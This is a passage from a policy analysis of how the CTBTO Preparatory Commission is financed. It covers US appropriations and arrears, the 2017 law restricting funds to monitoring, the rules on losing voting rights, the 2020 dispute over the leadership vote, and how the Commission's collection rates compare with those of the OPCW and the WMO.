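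Contrary to the argument, they have not used this power to raise the budget at the large payers' expense. The Commission's budget has lost value since 2007 and is now frozen. This is probably because the preference for consensus lets a large payer resist an increase that would add little to most members' bills.

Dependence on a few payers is the more serious weakness. According to CTBTO, 95 signatories, a majority, had paid their 2026 dues in full by 23 August 2026. They included Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France, but under the formula their combined share was only about half of the total. China and Russia had paid in part, and the United States was not listed as having paid in full or in part.

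The Commission could reduce this dependence by setting a lower ceiling, but limiting the United States and China to 10% each would raise the other members' bills by about 40%. Governments that have just frozen the budget are unlikely to agree to that, so the Commission's income will continue to depend heavily on decisions in Washington and Beijing.

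## How does the United States pay, and on what conditions?

The United States pays its dues to the Commission from a foreign-aid account that Congress funds each year, and since 2017 American law has restricted the money to the monitoring system. Under the formula, the United States owes about $33.7 million for 2026. The amount it actually pays depends on a budget process in which the Commission is a very small item.

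### From the budget request to Vienna

The State Department pays the Commission from an account called Nonproliferation, Anti-terrorism, Demining and Related Programs (NADR), which also covers work such as clearing landmines and helping foreign police investigate terrorists. It pays its dues to more than 40 international organisations, including the UN and NATO, from a different account, Contributions to International Organizations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2025).

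The president asks Congress for a total for the account. The House and Senate then agree on a figure in the yearly act that funds the State Department, and attach a statement setting minimum sums for some programmes. The entries in OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs* show that the White House budget office releases the money line by line. The department can then pay the Commission in Vienna.

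Congress often passes full-year appropriations late. Fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but Congress passed the full-year act only on 3 February 2026, according to a later update by the Congressional Research Service. The Commission's financial year, which follows the calendar year, had begun a month earlier.

The choice of account has cost the Commission money. In June 2007 the United States paid it $10.0 million, down from $14.2 million the year before, even though the government was running on a stopgap budget that should have kept spending level. According to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2009), a report for members of Congress, a State Department official explained that the account had to fund other priorities. The department paid another $3.5 million that September, just enough to restore the vote the United States had lost.

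Congress can also give more than the president requests. In 1998 a Senate subcommittee cut the Clinton administration's request for $28.9 million, and the full Senate restored it by 49 votes to 44, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Restores CTBT PrepCom Funding* (1998). For fiscal 2008 George W. Bush's administration asked for $18.0 million. The House voted for $10.0 million and a Senate committee recommended $28.0 million. Congress settled on $24.0 million, which an across-the-board cut reduced to $23.8 million. The United States paid that amount on 25 February 2008.

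Congress has recently given the Commission's funding less protection. For fiscal 2026, Congress put $870 million into NADR. The table in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B-National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026* sets minimums of $95 million for the International Atomic Energy Agency and $265 million for demining and destroying conventional weapons, but none for the Commission. The Commission's money has to come out of the remaining $510 million, which the department can divide more freely.

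For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for only $745 million for the account, of which $290 million is for arms control and nonproliferation. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes how that $290 million would support the International Atomic Energy Agency and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, but does not mention the Commission or the test-ban treaty in that part of the request. The department may still intend to pay the Commission something, since it does not break down the $290 million by recipient.

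### What Washington requested, voted and paid

The table compares American funding with the Commission's bills. The figures up to 2009 come from Medalia and from the Arms Control Association's *Congress Must Remedy Past U.S. Funding Shortfalls for Global Nuclear Test Monitoring* (2007). The bills for 2026 and 2027 are calculated from the formula at an exchange rate of $1.17 to the euro. A dash marks a missing figure.

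| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Paid | Billed for the calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | — | $14.4m | $14.2m | about $21m |
| 2007 | $19.8m | $14.4m | $13.5m | $23.4m |
| 2008 | $18.0m | $23.8m | $23.8m | about $24m |
| 2009 | $9.9m | $10.2m for the first five months | — | about $24m |
| 2026 | — | no separate sum | none listed by 23 August | $33.7m |
| 2027 | no separate sum | — | — | about $33.7m |

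In 2007, signatories had to provide $47.077 million plus €48.564 million, a total of $113.4 million at the exchange rate in May. The American share was 22.3%, or $25.3 million. The Commission subtracted $292,384 for the American share of an old cash surplus and $1,592,000 for services to two stations, which left a bill of $23.4 million.

The United States' payment in fiscal 2007 equalled 58% of that bill. It had also paid less than its dues in earlier years (between $16.6 million and $18.9 million a year from 2002 to 2005). Each new payment therefore went first towards the previous year's balance, which left more of the current bill unpaid. By May 2007 the United States owed $14.9 million from earlier years.

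Medalia attributes these arrears to the Bush administration's policy of requesting money only for the monitoring system, but that can explain only part of them. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had withheld about $800,000 a year for on-site inspection since 2002, which comes to roughly $4 million by the end of 2006. If the administration had paid only for the stations, the data centre and the network linking them, it would still have owed nearly 70% of the full bill, or about $17.7 million for 2007, and it paid $4 million less than that.

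### Why Washington treats the payment as voluntary

The Senate has never approved the treaty. Bill Clinton submitted it in September 1997, and the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when ratification needed two-thirds in favour. Without ratification, supporters of the payment cannot cite a treaty obligation, and must persuade Congress to provide the money again each year.

The Bush administration opposed the treaty but supported the monitoring system because it wanted the data. In February 2005, Senator Joseph Biden asked Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice why the administration proposed cutting the contribution by $7.65 million. Rice replied that the cut did not signal a change in policy and that the United States still supported the Commission's work on the monitoring system, according to the exchange reprinted in Vote Smart's *Department of State, Foreign Operations,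 and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2006*. In its fiscal 2007 budget request, the administration stated that none of the money would support activities unrelated to that system.

Even supporters of the treaty have called the payments voluntary, as Senator John Kerry did in a January 2009 written question urging Hillary Clinton, the incoming Secretary of State, to pay in full. Yet Medalia describes the same sums as "assessed contributions", and in 2007 the United States paid just enough to restore its vote. Washington has thus treated the payments as optional at home while accepting the Commission's accounts of what it owes.

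This can put the Commission's US funding at risk when an administration wants to cut spending. The White House's request for fiscal 2026, reprinted in Hill Heat's *POSTPONED Markup of FY26 National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2025), proposed to pause "most assessed and all voluntary contributions" to international organisations. Under that wording, the United States might have continued to pay some dues but would have paused every voluntary payment. It is unclear whether the White House meant to include money from NADR. Congress largely rejected the proposal and kept NADR at its 2025 level.

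### The law that limits the money to monitoring

In 2016 Senator Tom Cotton and 11 other Republicans introduced a bill to cut off U.S. funding for the Commission if the UN Security Council adopted a resolution obliging the United States not to act against the treaty's purpose. Marco Rubio, now Secretary of State, was one of the sponsors. That September the Council adopted Resolution 2310, which called for the treaty's early entry into force and for states to keep refraining from nuclear tests.

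According to the Arms Control Association's *Amendment on CTBTO Funding Undermines Global Test Ban*, Cotton and Representative Joe Wilson introduced a new bill in February 2017, and Wilson then added its contents to the House version of the annual defence act. The Senate's version had no such provision, but negotiators from the two chambers kept it, and Donald Trump signed the act on 12 December 2017. Section 1279E bars American contributions to the Commission except for funds related to the monitoring system, and declares that Resolution 2310 places no obligation on the United States. Sanders-Zakre's *Defense Bill Restricts CTBTO Funding* reports that supporters argued the country should not pay for a treaty the Senate had not ratified, while opponents feared the provision would weaken the worldwide pause in testing.

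The law turned the Bush administration's policy into a rule that later presidents cannot drop on their own. It clearly excludes preparations for on-site inspection and promotion of the treaty. By DiNanno's account of what Congress insisted on, it also excludes general overheads in Vienna. The data centre and the communications network are harder to classify, because the stations would be of little use without them. If the 2026 bill were divided in the same proportions as the Commission's budget for 2000, the monitoring system would account for half of it, or about $17 million. Including the data centre and communications would raise that to about $25 million.

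But the United States could probably pay its whole bill without breaking the law. Half of the 2026 budget is about $75 million. If the Secretariat spent all $33.7 million of American money on the monitoring system, other signatories would still pay more than half of that system's costs, and the rest of their dues could cover inspections and offices. The $23.8 million that Congress voted for 2008 was also designated for monitoring, and the Commission counted it towards American dues. For this reason, the Arms Control Association's *Final NDAA Restricts CTBTO Funding* expected that the law might make no real difference to total monitoring funds, and objected mainly to the signal it sent.

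The law was still in force in June 2026, when Representative Foster of Illinois proposed repealing it in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

### Stations and services in kind

The Defense Department separately pays for the American part of the monitoring system. Its Nuclear Arms Control Technologies programme maintains and improves the stations and laboratories, and planned to start operating a 32nd station in fiscal 2026, according to HigherGov's *Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction Systems Development*. The stations send data to American agencies and the international network. DiNanno puts the cost at millions of dollars a year.

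The United States also pays some of its dues by doing work for stations elsewhere. The Commission took $1,592,000, or about 6%, off the 2007 bill in return for American services to a seismic station in South Korea and a radionuclide station in Antarctica. The American pledge to rebuild station HA4, by contrast, is in addition to its dues.

### DiNanno's case against paying as before

Thomas DiNanno wrote the fullest recent case against the present arrangement while Biden was president, probably in late 2022 or early 2023. I infer the date from his newest example of Russian misconduct, the refusal to resume inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. In 2025 he became Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, which gave him much more influence over the question.

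DiNanno begins by arguing that the United States was giving about $29 million a year to an "interim" body that was nearly three decades old, while Russia modernised its arsenal, China expanded its own without any treaty limits, and North Korea kept building. The Commission could cite a sharp fall in nuclear tests, but this had not led to fewer weapons, so the treaty's supporters were judging its success by a poor measure of the danger.

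He also thinks Americans pay twice. They fund their own stations through the Defense Department and help fund other countries' stations through the Commission. He would have the United States pay about 22% of the upkeep of its stations, matching its share of the UN budget, and have the Commission pay the rest.

DiNanno argues that Russia and China can switch off their stations without consequences. A Russian station stopped sending data after a nuclear-powered cruise missile failed in a test in 2019, possibly to hide information about the fallout. The State Department's 2020 compliance report found that China often blocked data from its stations. DiNanno wants the Commission to hold such states to account and its Executive Secretary to criticise them openly. He argues that the United States has no legal duty to pay, so it can make its funding conditional on clear goals.

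His figure of $29 million is about right. The formula gives $31.4 million for 2026 if one euro counts as one dollar, and the budget was smaller when he wrote. His total of hundreds of millions is not an exaggeration either, since the United States paid $124 million in fiscal 2002-2008 alone. He concedes that the yearly sum is relatively small, and the $700 million he gives as the price of one B-21 bomber would cover it for 24 years.

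The complaint that the United States pays twice is partly right. DiNanno suggests that it may be the only country that funds the running of its own stations, but every host of an auxiliary seismic station is supposed to do so. The Commission has also already credited the United States for some work, through the 2007 deduction. That credit was small and covered stations in South Korea and Antarctica, so it does not settle who should pay for stations in the United States.

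His remedy would mostly move costs to other governments. If the Defense Department handed $10 million of station costs to the Commission, and the Commission raised its budget to match, the United States would pay about $2.3 million of that through its dues and save $7.7 million. But with the budget frozen, the Commission would have to cut $10 million elsewhere, most likely from the maintenance of other stations.

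DiNanno's strongest point is the one about Russia and China. A station's data matter most when its host has something to hide, so a network whose stations stop sending data at such times is less useful than its coverage on a map suggests. However, a state that withholds data now breaks no treaty in force. The test-ban treaty would create the legal duty DiNanno wants, but it cannot take effect until the United States ratifies it.

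His legal argument overlooks the 1996 resolution, and the Bush administration, which he credits with ending any obligation, went on paying.

### The case for paying

Supporters answer that the United States gets all of the network's data for about a fifth of the cost. Under the formula, other signatories owe $3.43 for each dollar of American dues. Hillary Clinton told the Senate in 2009 that the system helped the country detect very small nuclear tests better than it could alone. The Bush administration also described the system as a supplement to American capabilities, even though it opposed the treaty.

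Much of the network's value to the United States comes from where its stations are. The United States has its own satellites and seismic networks, but it cannot simply build a station in Russia or China. DiNanno complained that the network's stations there sometimes stop transmitting, which suggests that they usually do transmit. According to the Arms Control Association, when North Korea tested its first weapon in October 2006, the network's seismic stations detected an explosion of less than a kiloton, and its air-sampling stations found radioactive gases that identified it as nuclear.

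There is no published estimate of what the United States would have to spend to replace the data it uses, but the Commission's budget allows a rough comparison. Verification costs about $119 million a year, and the United States pays 28% of that. Collecting the data itself would save money only if it could meet its needs with less than 28% of the Commission's present verification work, assuming the same prices and the consent of every host country. That seems unlikely for a worldwide network, although American agencies may need only some of the stations.

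Critics reply that the data are less useful than they look. A state could muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, or test in a remote ocean where nobody could tell who was responsible. Very small explosions can fall below the detection threshold, and the United States has accused Russia of conducting tests with a very low yield. But a US National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that adversaries could not significantly advance their weapons through tests too small to detect, and that verification was better than people generally supposed. If the panel was right, the network can be worth having without detecting every explosion.

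Another objection is that every member receives the data, including states that may want to cheat, and the data could show them where the network is weak. An open system does carry this risk, but refusing to pay would not remove it. Other members would keep their access, and the United States would have less influence over how the Commission ran the stations.

The claim that the data are worth the price therefore holds up reasonably well, but it does not fully answer someone who wants to stop paying. Under the 1996 resolution, a late payer loses its vote but still receives the data, so the United States could stop paying for some time without being cut off. When four senior American statesmen, including the former Republican secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, urged the country in January 2008 to support the monitoring system even before ratifying the treaty, they could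 not rely on the threat of losing the data. The practical reason to pay is that the stations wear out, and China is the only other signatory that owes at least a third as much as the United States towards keeping them running.

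## What happens to a state that does not pay?

A signatory that has not paid its dues in full within a year of the Commission's request loses its vote until it pays. It remains a member and still receives the monitoring data. The United States lost its vote in every year from 2003 to 2009, usually for a few months, and many officials in Washington hardly minded. The penalty mattered much more in 2020, when members chose the next head of the Secretariat and about a third of them could not vote.

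### The 365-day rule

Paragraph 5(b) of the CTBTO's 1996 resolution gives each signatory 365 days to pay, counted from the day it receives the request. Judging by the American cases, the Commission applies this deadline on 1 January. A state that still owes part of one year's dues on that date loses its vote until the Commission receives the rest.

A state that is $100 short loses its vote just like one that has paid nothing. But the new year's bill does not count until its own 365 days are up, so a state can pay every bill in December, after the Commission has had to get through the year without the money, and never lose its vote.

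The one exception is that the Commission may let a late payer vote if it is satisfied that the state failed to pay because of "conditions beyond the control of the member". The resolution does not define these conditions. The other members have to decide, if necessary by a two-thirds majority, so a state that pleads hardship depends on the goodwill of governments that have paid.

The treaty has a milder rule, which will apply only after entry into force. Under Article II, paragraph 11, a member loses its vote when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years. The same hardship exception applies.

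The difference is large for a state that pays only part of its bill. Suppose a state is billed $100 a year and pays $50. Under the Commission's rule, it loses its vote at the start of the second year because half of the first bill is still unpaid. Its next $50 clears that debt and restores its vote. But by the third year it owes the whole second bill, so it loses its vote again and cannot regain it unless it pays more than $50 a year. Under the treaty's rule, it would keep its vote until the end of the fourth year, when its debt reached $200.

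Even specialists have confused the two rules. In early 2007, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Funding for CTBTO Lags* quoted the treaty's rule and a Vienna diplomat who expected the United States to lose its vote "sometime in 2008-2009". The United States had already lost its vote because, as Medalia notes, the resolution governs voting for now.

The UN also uses a two-year rule. By February 2026, nine of its members had lost their votes in the General Assembly, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Commission has almost the same membership, but 83 of its signatories, including the United States, had not fully paid their 2025 dues by the end of that year and stood to lose their votes.

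### The American suspensions

The United States first lost its vote in 2003 because it had not paid all of its 2002 dues by the end of that year. Its payments went first towards the previous year's balance, so each year it regained its vote after a few months and lost it again the following January.

By May 2007 it owed $38.3 million, including the $14.9 million from earlier years. It had been without a vote since 1 January. (The Washington Times (2007) reported that the suspension had begun only in mid-May, but Medalia's date fits the way the Commission applied the rule in other years.)

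To regain its vote, the United States had to pay only what it still owed from before 2007, not the whole $38.3 million. *Nuclear Weapons* (Medalia, 2007) put that amount at $13,027,172 after credits. On 4 June the United States paid $10.0 million, about $3 million too little. If it had paid $14.2 million, as it did the year before, it would have regained its vote at once.

It therefore had no vote when the Commission met that month, at a session mostly about the lack of money. The Commission expected to be $29.1 million short of its $110 million budget that year. The United States was $28 million behind, and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Iran were also late. Tibor Toth, then the Executive Secretary, asked signatories to consider giving extra money "on an exceptional basis", so that states that had paid would help cover for those that had not. The Commission told Medalia that the shortfall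 made it hard to build more stations and to maintain the existing ones properly.

The United States paid a further $3.5 million and regained its vote on 1 October, in time for the November session. It lost the vote again three months later because most of its 2007 bill was still unpaid on 1 January 2008. Almost all of the $13.5 million it had paid in 2007 had gone towards older debts. The Commission said it would take $23.8 million to restore the vote, and Medalia records that the United States paid that sum on 25 February.

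That payment cleared the 2007 bill but left most of the 2008 bill unpaid. The Commission had warned that the United States was so far behind that it would have to pay at least a full year's dues every year to keep its vote. The United States lost its vote again on 1 January 2009. Three weeks later it owed $31.7 million plus €10.8 million, including the 2009 bill, according to Medalia.

This suspension ended in February 2009, a month after Barack Obama became president. The United States paid $20.5 million, which cleared all its debts from earlier years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Obama Shifts U.S. Stance on CTBTO Funding*. It still owed $24 million for 2009. Obama then asked Congress for $26 million for fiscal 2010, the first request since the Clinton administration to cover a full year's dues, and Congress provided $30 million. The $26 million would only have paid the 2009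 bill, so the United States was still paying about a year late, though it was no longer falling further behind.

The suspensions had very little effect on the United States. The Commission held its first session of each year in June, so the 2008 and 2009 suspensions were over before it met. From 2007 to 2009, the United States was without a vote at only one session, in June 2007, and the Commission was still taking all its decisions by consensus.

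Under the treaty's rule, the United States would have kept its vote in those years, because a state loses its vote only when its debts reach two years' dues. The United States owed $14.9 million from earlier years in 2007 and $20.5 million in early 2009, each less than one year's dues.

### The 2020 dispute

The Commission appoints the Executive Secretary, who runs the Secretariat. In 2020 it had to choose who would hold the post from August 2021. Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso was near the end of his second four-year term and was willing to serve a third. Australia nominated Robert Floyd, then head of its nuclear safeguards office. Australia, Britain, Germany, the United States and others opposed letting anyone serve a third term.

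More states than usual, over 70, were behind on their dues that July, partly because of the pandemic. Kimball (2020), in *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision*, reports that 29 of them asked for permission to vote under the hardship exception. PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, reports 25. After months of talks failed, members voted on three proposals in October.

| Proposal | States that would vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour |
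|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Group | all 29 | 35 | 42 | 12 | 45% |
| Russia | 15 | 43 | 42 | 14 | 51% |
| Canada | 9 | 52 | 20 | 16 | 72% |

Each proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so only Canada's passed. Members had never before settled a matter by a two-thirds majority in the Commission's 24 years, according to PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening*.

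Supporters of including all 29 argued that the pandemic had hurt many of them and that some were also at war. Other governments, most of them Western, replied that giving votes automatically to states that had not paid would set a bad precedent. They had a point, because the rule has no effect if every application for an exception succeeds. But the pandemic was about as clear a case of conditions beyond a government's control as the Commission is likely to see.

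Russia offered a compromise list of 15 states. Yemen was on it because of its civil war, and the others had paid part of their arrears or agreed to a payment plan. The Russian ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, said members had agreed on these criteria in July. France, Germany and Switzerland had voted against the African proposal but supported this one. The United States strongly opposed it, apparently because it would have given Iran a vote.

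Canada's shorter list restored voting rights to Afghanistan, Comoros, Ecuador, Libya, Panama, Peru, Sudan and Yemen. The ninth state, Botswana, didn't need the exception because it had regained its rights by paying its arrears before the vote. That left 123 of 184 states able to vote.

Ulyanov called the outcome "politically motivated". Russia had its own reasons to say so, but the lists give him some support. Afghanistan, Gambia, Iran, Libya and Sudan all had payment plans and were on Russia's list, but Canada's list left out Gambia and Iran. There may have been a good reason for the difference, such as the wars in Afghanistan, Libya and Sudan, but Ecuador, Panama and Peru were not at war and got their votes back. When members apply a vague exception by voting on a list of countries, they will find it hard to set aside their opinions of each government.

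It mattered which states could vote. The Arms Control Association's *Pandemic Delays CTBTO Leadership Vote* (2020) reported that a pandemic lockdown in Vienna had delayed the November election. When members voted in December, Floyd fell one vote short of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Finally Settle on Next Leader for CTBTO*. With two candidates and a two-thirds threshold, the winner needs at least twice as many votes as the loser, so each extra vote for Zerbo would have required Floyd to win two more. How the excluded states would have voted is unknown, but the threshold helps explain why the African Group, whose proposal would have admitted all of them, and the governments that opposed a third term for Zerbo cared so much about whether states with unpaid bills could vote.

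The Commission had to start the vote again, and this time it let more states take part. On 26 March 2021 it decided to invite every state that had voted in December, along with new signatories and states that were paying their arrears, according to the news site InDepthNews. A state that had voted in December could therefore take part even if it had since missed the deadline for its 2020 dues. Floyd won and took over from Zerbo on 1 August 2021.

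### Payment plans

Under a payment plan, a state agrees to pay off its arrears over time. The resolution does not mention such plans, though it leaves the Commission to develop funding procedures that the treaty does not cover.

Payment plans give states with large debts a reason to start paying. Debts build up while a government is at war or cut off from its money, and the rule then requires the state to pay the full overdue amount before it can vote again. Without a plan, a state that owes five years' dues gains nothing under the rule by paying one year's.

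But a plan does not restore the vote by itself. The state still has to finish paying or persuade the other members to apply the hardship exception, and in 2020 Gambia and Iran failed to do so. This weakens the incentive to follow a plan, because a government that keeps to its instalments may reasonably expect something in return before the last one.

Of the five states with payment plans, only Gambia had paid its 2025 dues in full by the end of that year, according to CTBTO's list. Afghanistan, Iran, Libya and Sudan are not listed as having paid even part of theirs. They may have been paying off older bills first, as the United States did in 2007, so they had not necessarily abandoned their plans, but the list suggests that five years had not been enough for them to catch up. None of the eight states that got their votes back in 2020 had paid its 2025 dues in full by the end of 2025, though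 Ecuador, Panama and Peru had paid part.

### Does losing the vote make states pay?

Every signatory has one vote, whatever it pays. Under the formula, keeping that vote in 2026 costs the United States about $33.7 million, roughly 22,000 times the $1,530 or so it costs Burundi. The threat of losing a vote is therefore weakest against the states whose contributions matter most. If governments paid only to keep their votes, the Commission would easily collect its smallest bills but hardly any of its largest ones.

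Losing the vote matters even less because the Commission works by consensus. A state without a vote keeps its seat and can still argue, lobby and object like any other member. The loss matters only when the other members give up on consensus and vote, which they did not do in the Commission's first 24 years. Opponents of the treaty in Washington argued in 2007 that a vote was of little use in a body that worked by consensus, and pointed out that 87 states had lost theirs.

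The Washington Times reported that most of the political appointees dealing with the matter were not worried, and pointed out that the United States would still receive the data. Intelligence officials and some civil servants were more worried, but mainly about getting stations built in places like China and Iran. One official also said that no Americans could work for the Commission until the country had paid, but the resolution requires only that staff come from signatory states, and the United States was still one.

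Still, the penalty seems to have had some effect even on the United States. In September 2007 the country owed $28 million and needed to pay about $3 million to regain its vote. It paid $3.5 million, which suggests that somebody in the government wanted the vote back. But the rule can achieve little against a large payer. It got the United States to clear the oldest part of its debt but not to pay the current bill, and the arrears shrank only after Congress had approved more money and a new administration had changed the policy.

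Supporters of the treaty feared that American arrears would encourage others to stop paying. In May 2007 the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and China complained that "a major contributor" had left nearly $15 million unpaid. The number of states without a vote fell from 87 that month to 79 in January 2009 and 60 in November 2009, so there is no sign in these figures that others followed the American example. The comparison is rough because late payers catch up during the year. But that pattern alone would have made the January figure the highest, and it was lower than the figure for May 2007.

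The penalty works better when members expect a contested vote. Botswana paid its arrears just before the October 2020 decision. The number of states able to vote then rose from 123 to a projected 150 by the next election in 2021, and only one of the additional states was a new signatory. Most of the other 26 or so must have paid, or been expected to pay. Some would have paid anyway, but a close election probably led them to pay sooner. However, the Commission chooses an Executive Secretary only once every four years, and most of these states owe it very little.

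The rule does affect more poor countries than rich ones. Diplomats told PassBlue that the states asking for their votes back in 2020 were mostly developing countries in Africa, South America, the Middle East and South Asia, along with a few small islands. Five of those that Kimball names, Afghanistan, Comoros, Gambia, Sudan and Yemen, are on the UN's list of least developed countries. A cap for that group limits what each owes for 2026 to about $15,300, so together they owe at most about $76,500, or about 0.05% of the budget. The Commission spent months arguing over the states in arrears, though the debts of several could hardly have affected its work.

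The imbalance was even greater in November 2009. The United States had cleared its older debts and could vote, but it still owed $6.7 million plus €10.8 million for that year. All other signatories together owed $13.1 million plus €2.3 million. At the exchange rate then, about $1.50 to the euro, the United States owed $23 million, and everyone else, including the 60 states that had no vote, owed $16.5 million. Whether a state can vote depends on the age of its debt, regardless of the size.

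The rule may still be fair in some cases. Haiti, Myanmar and Niger had all paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of that year, so poverty or war does not always prevent payment. When a government fails to pay $1,530, the cause may be a blocked bank transfer or an official who never dealt with the request for payment. A penalty does some good if it prompts the official to act. But a small state that loses its vote loses most of its formal influence over the Commission, while a large payer can still bargain with the money it withholds.

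Under the treaty's milder rule, many of these small states could keep their votes by paying part of what they owe. A large contributor could also fall much further behind without losing its vote. Based on its 2026 dues, the United States could owe up to about $67 million before it lost its vote.

The resolution does not provide for the Commission to press large debtors harder by withholding data, and doing so would probably be a mistake. American stations supply data to the network, so the United States could retaliate by withholding that data. Poorer members would lose access too. For now, the only other pressure is publicity, which the Commission uses gently. Its regular lists, such as the one for 26 July 2026, name the states that have paid in full or in part, but not those that have paid nothing.

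## How reliable is the income, and would a treaty in force make it safer?

The Commission collected about 84% of its dues in 2025, down from about 95% in 2024, and the United States owed most of the unpaid amount. A treaty in force probably would not have prevented this. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, yet in November 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was missing a quarter of its budget, largely because of the United States.

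### The fall in 2025

A collection rate is the share of a year's dues that has been paid by a given date. CTBTO reports separate rates for the dollar and euro parts of the dues.

| Date | Dollar part | Euro part |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| 31 December 2025 | 84.3% | 83.5% |

Signatories left about $24 million of their 2025 dues unpaid ($12.8 million plus €9.5 million, at $1.17 to the euro). This estimate assumes that the dues equalled the budget. The true figure is probably a little lower, because miscellaneous income reduces what signatories owe. At the 2024 collection rates, they would have left about $8 million unpaid, so the fall in the collection rate cost the Commission about $16 million.

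The 2025 gap of $24 million is 16% of the budget, or about eight weeks' worth, which is smaller than the 26% gap the Secretariat expected in mid-2007. But it is nearly six times what the budget freeze would cost in 2026 if prices rise by 3%, so late payment is currently a much bigger threat to the Commission's income than inflation.

Some of this money will probably arrive eventually. The United States, for example, cleared all its older debts in February 2009. Meanwhile, the Secretariat has to pay salaries and station operators with the cash it has.

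The number of states that pay is a poor guide to how much money the Commission receives. At the end of 2025, it had received about 84% of that year's dues, although only 104 of the 187 signatories (56%) had paid in full. Another 20 had paid part of their dues for the year, and 63 had paid none.

### How much of the gap was American?

The CTBTO lists the United States among the 20 states that had paid part of their 2025 dues, but does not give amounts. The unpaid US share can still be estimated, because nearly all the other large contributors had paid in full. Mexico was the only other state with a share above 1% that had not paid in full. By the UN scale, Mexico and the other 81 states with unpaid bills together owe less than 4% of the total.

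Suppose signatories as a whole left a fraction g of the dues unpaid, the American share is s, and the other late payers' bills come to at most r. The fraction of its own bill that the United States left unpaid then lies between

(g − r)/s and g/s.

The lower figure assumes that the other late payers had paid nothing, and the upper figure assumes that they had paid in full. For the dollar part, g is 0.157, s is 0.2256 and r is 0.04, so the United States still owed 52% to 70% of its bill. For the euro part, it owed 55% to 73%. In total, it still owed between $18 million and $24 million of a bill of about $33.6 million. This unpaid amount was at least three-quarters of the whole shortfall.

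In 2024 the United States paid at least about 80% of the dollar part of its bill and 70% of the euro part. These minimums assume that the United States owed all the money missing that year. In 2025 it paid less than half of each part.

### The position in 2026

When CTBTO updated its payment list on 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid their 2026 dues in full and another 27, including China and Russia, had paid part of theirs. The United States was still not listed.

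China and Russia had both paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of that year, so they may pay in instalments, and China's part payment is not necessarily a bad sign. The rest of the membership also seems willing to keep paying. Nine states that still owed 2025 dues at the end of that year, including Nepal, Peru and Tunisia, had already paid in full for 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the United States has paid anything in 2026. In earlier years the Commission put American payments towards the oldest debt first, so the United States could have sent money in 2026 without appearing on the list for that year. But it cannot have paid off its 2025 bill by May, because that would have raised the collection rate for 2025 to at least 96%, and the European Union noted that month that the rate had improved only slightly since 31 December.

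Under the 365-day rule, the United States therefore almost certainly lost its vote on 1 January 2026, and it probably still had no vote in late August. To regain it by then, the United States would have had to pay the whole 2025 balance after mid-May and nothing towards 2026. That is possible, since in February 2008 it paid exactly the sum that restored its vote, but there is no sign that it did so this time.

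By the spring, other members were treating the shortfall as more than a delay. In May the EU invited the Secretariat to share any contingency plans in case the dues stayed unpaid. A month later, its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026) asked the Secretariat to keep sharing those plans and to explain to the Commission how it would deal with the "current financial situation".

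The 2027 budget also ran into difficulty. The working group on money and administration asked for a new version, which the Secretariat presented in July. According to CTBTO's *News and events*, the next full session was due on 25-27 November, five weeks before the budget year began.

So far the lack of money has had little visible effect on the monitoring. The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026), from late August, acknowledged that the stations' data availability had stayed high in the first half of the year. It also mentioned a general need for "potential savings" in discussing the future of on-site inspection. The Secretariat went ahead with its large inspection exercise in Namibia in November. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's interview with Floyd, *«Меня тревожит, когда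 государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

This is somewhat reassuring, but it is a poor guide to what happens if the arrears continue, because the Secretariat had been planning the exercise since at least 2025 and stations do not fail as soon as their spare parts are delayed. If the United States pays none of its 2026 dues by the end of the year, and other states leave about 3.5% of the total unpaid, the Commission will collect only about 74% of the total. That would leave it about $39 million short for 2026, on top of whatever remained unpaid from 2025.

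### Bodies whose treaties are in force

If the main problem were that the test-ban treaty is not in force, organisations whose treaties are in force should collect their dues more reliably. The nearest comparison is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. The United States ratified the OPCW's treaty in 1997.

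The OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in late November 2026, according to Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), a Reuters report. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the organisation's largest contributor had not paid in full for 2026. She planned to pause operations in December, which could interrupt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

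The Russian state agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) put the unpaid dues at about €20 million. It quoted Dallafior as having ordered every branch of the OPCW's secretariat to stop operational work from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027.

If that debt is all for 2026, the United States cannot owe all of it. At the UN's top rate of 22%, it would owe about €18 million of an €83 million budget, so other members must have owed at least €2 million. But €2 million alone would not have forced the OPCW to stop work.

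The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, also has a convention in force. It collected CHF 51.8 million of the CHF 69.7 million it billed for 2024 (WMO, 2025). The table compares these figures with the Commission's.

| Body | Treaty in force? | Date | Dues collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMO | Yes | End of 2023 | 74% |
| WMO | Yes | End of 2024 | 74% |
| Commission | No | End of 2024 | 93-95% |
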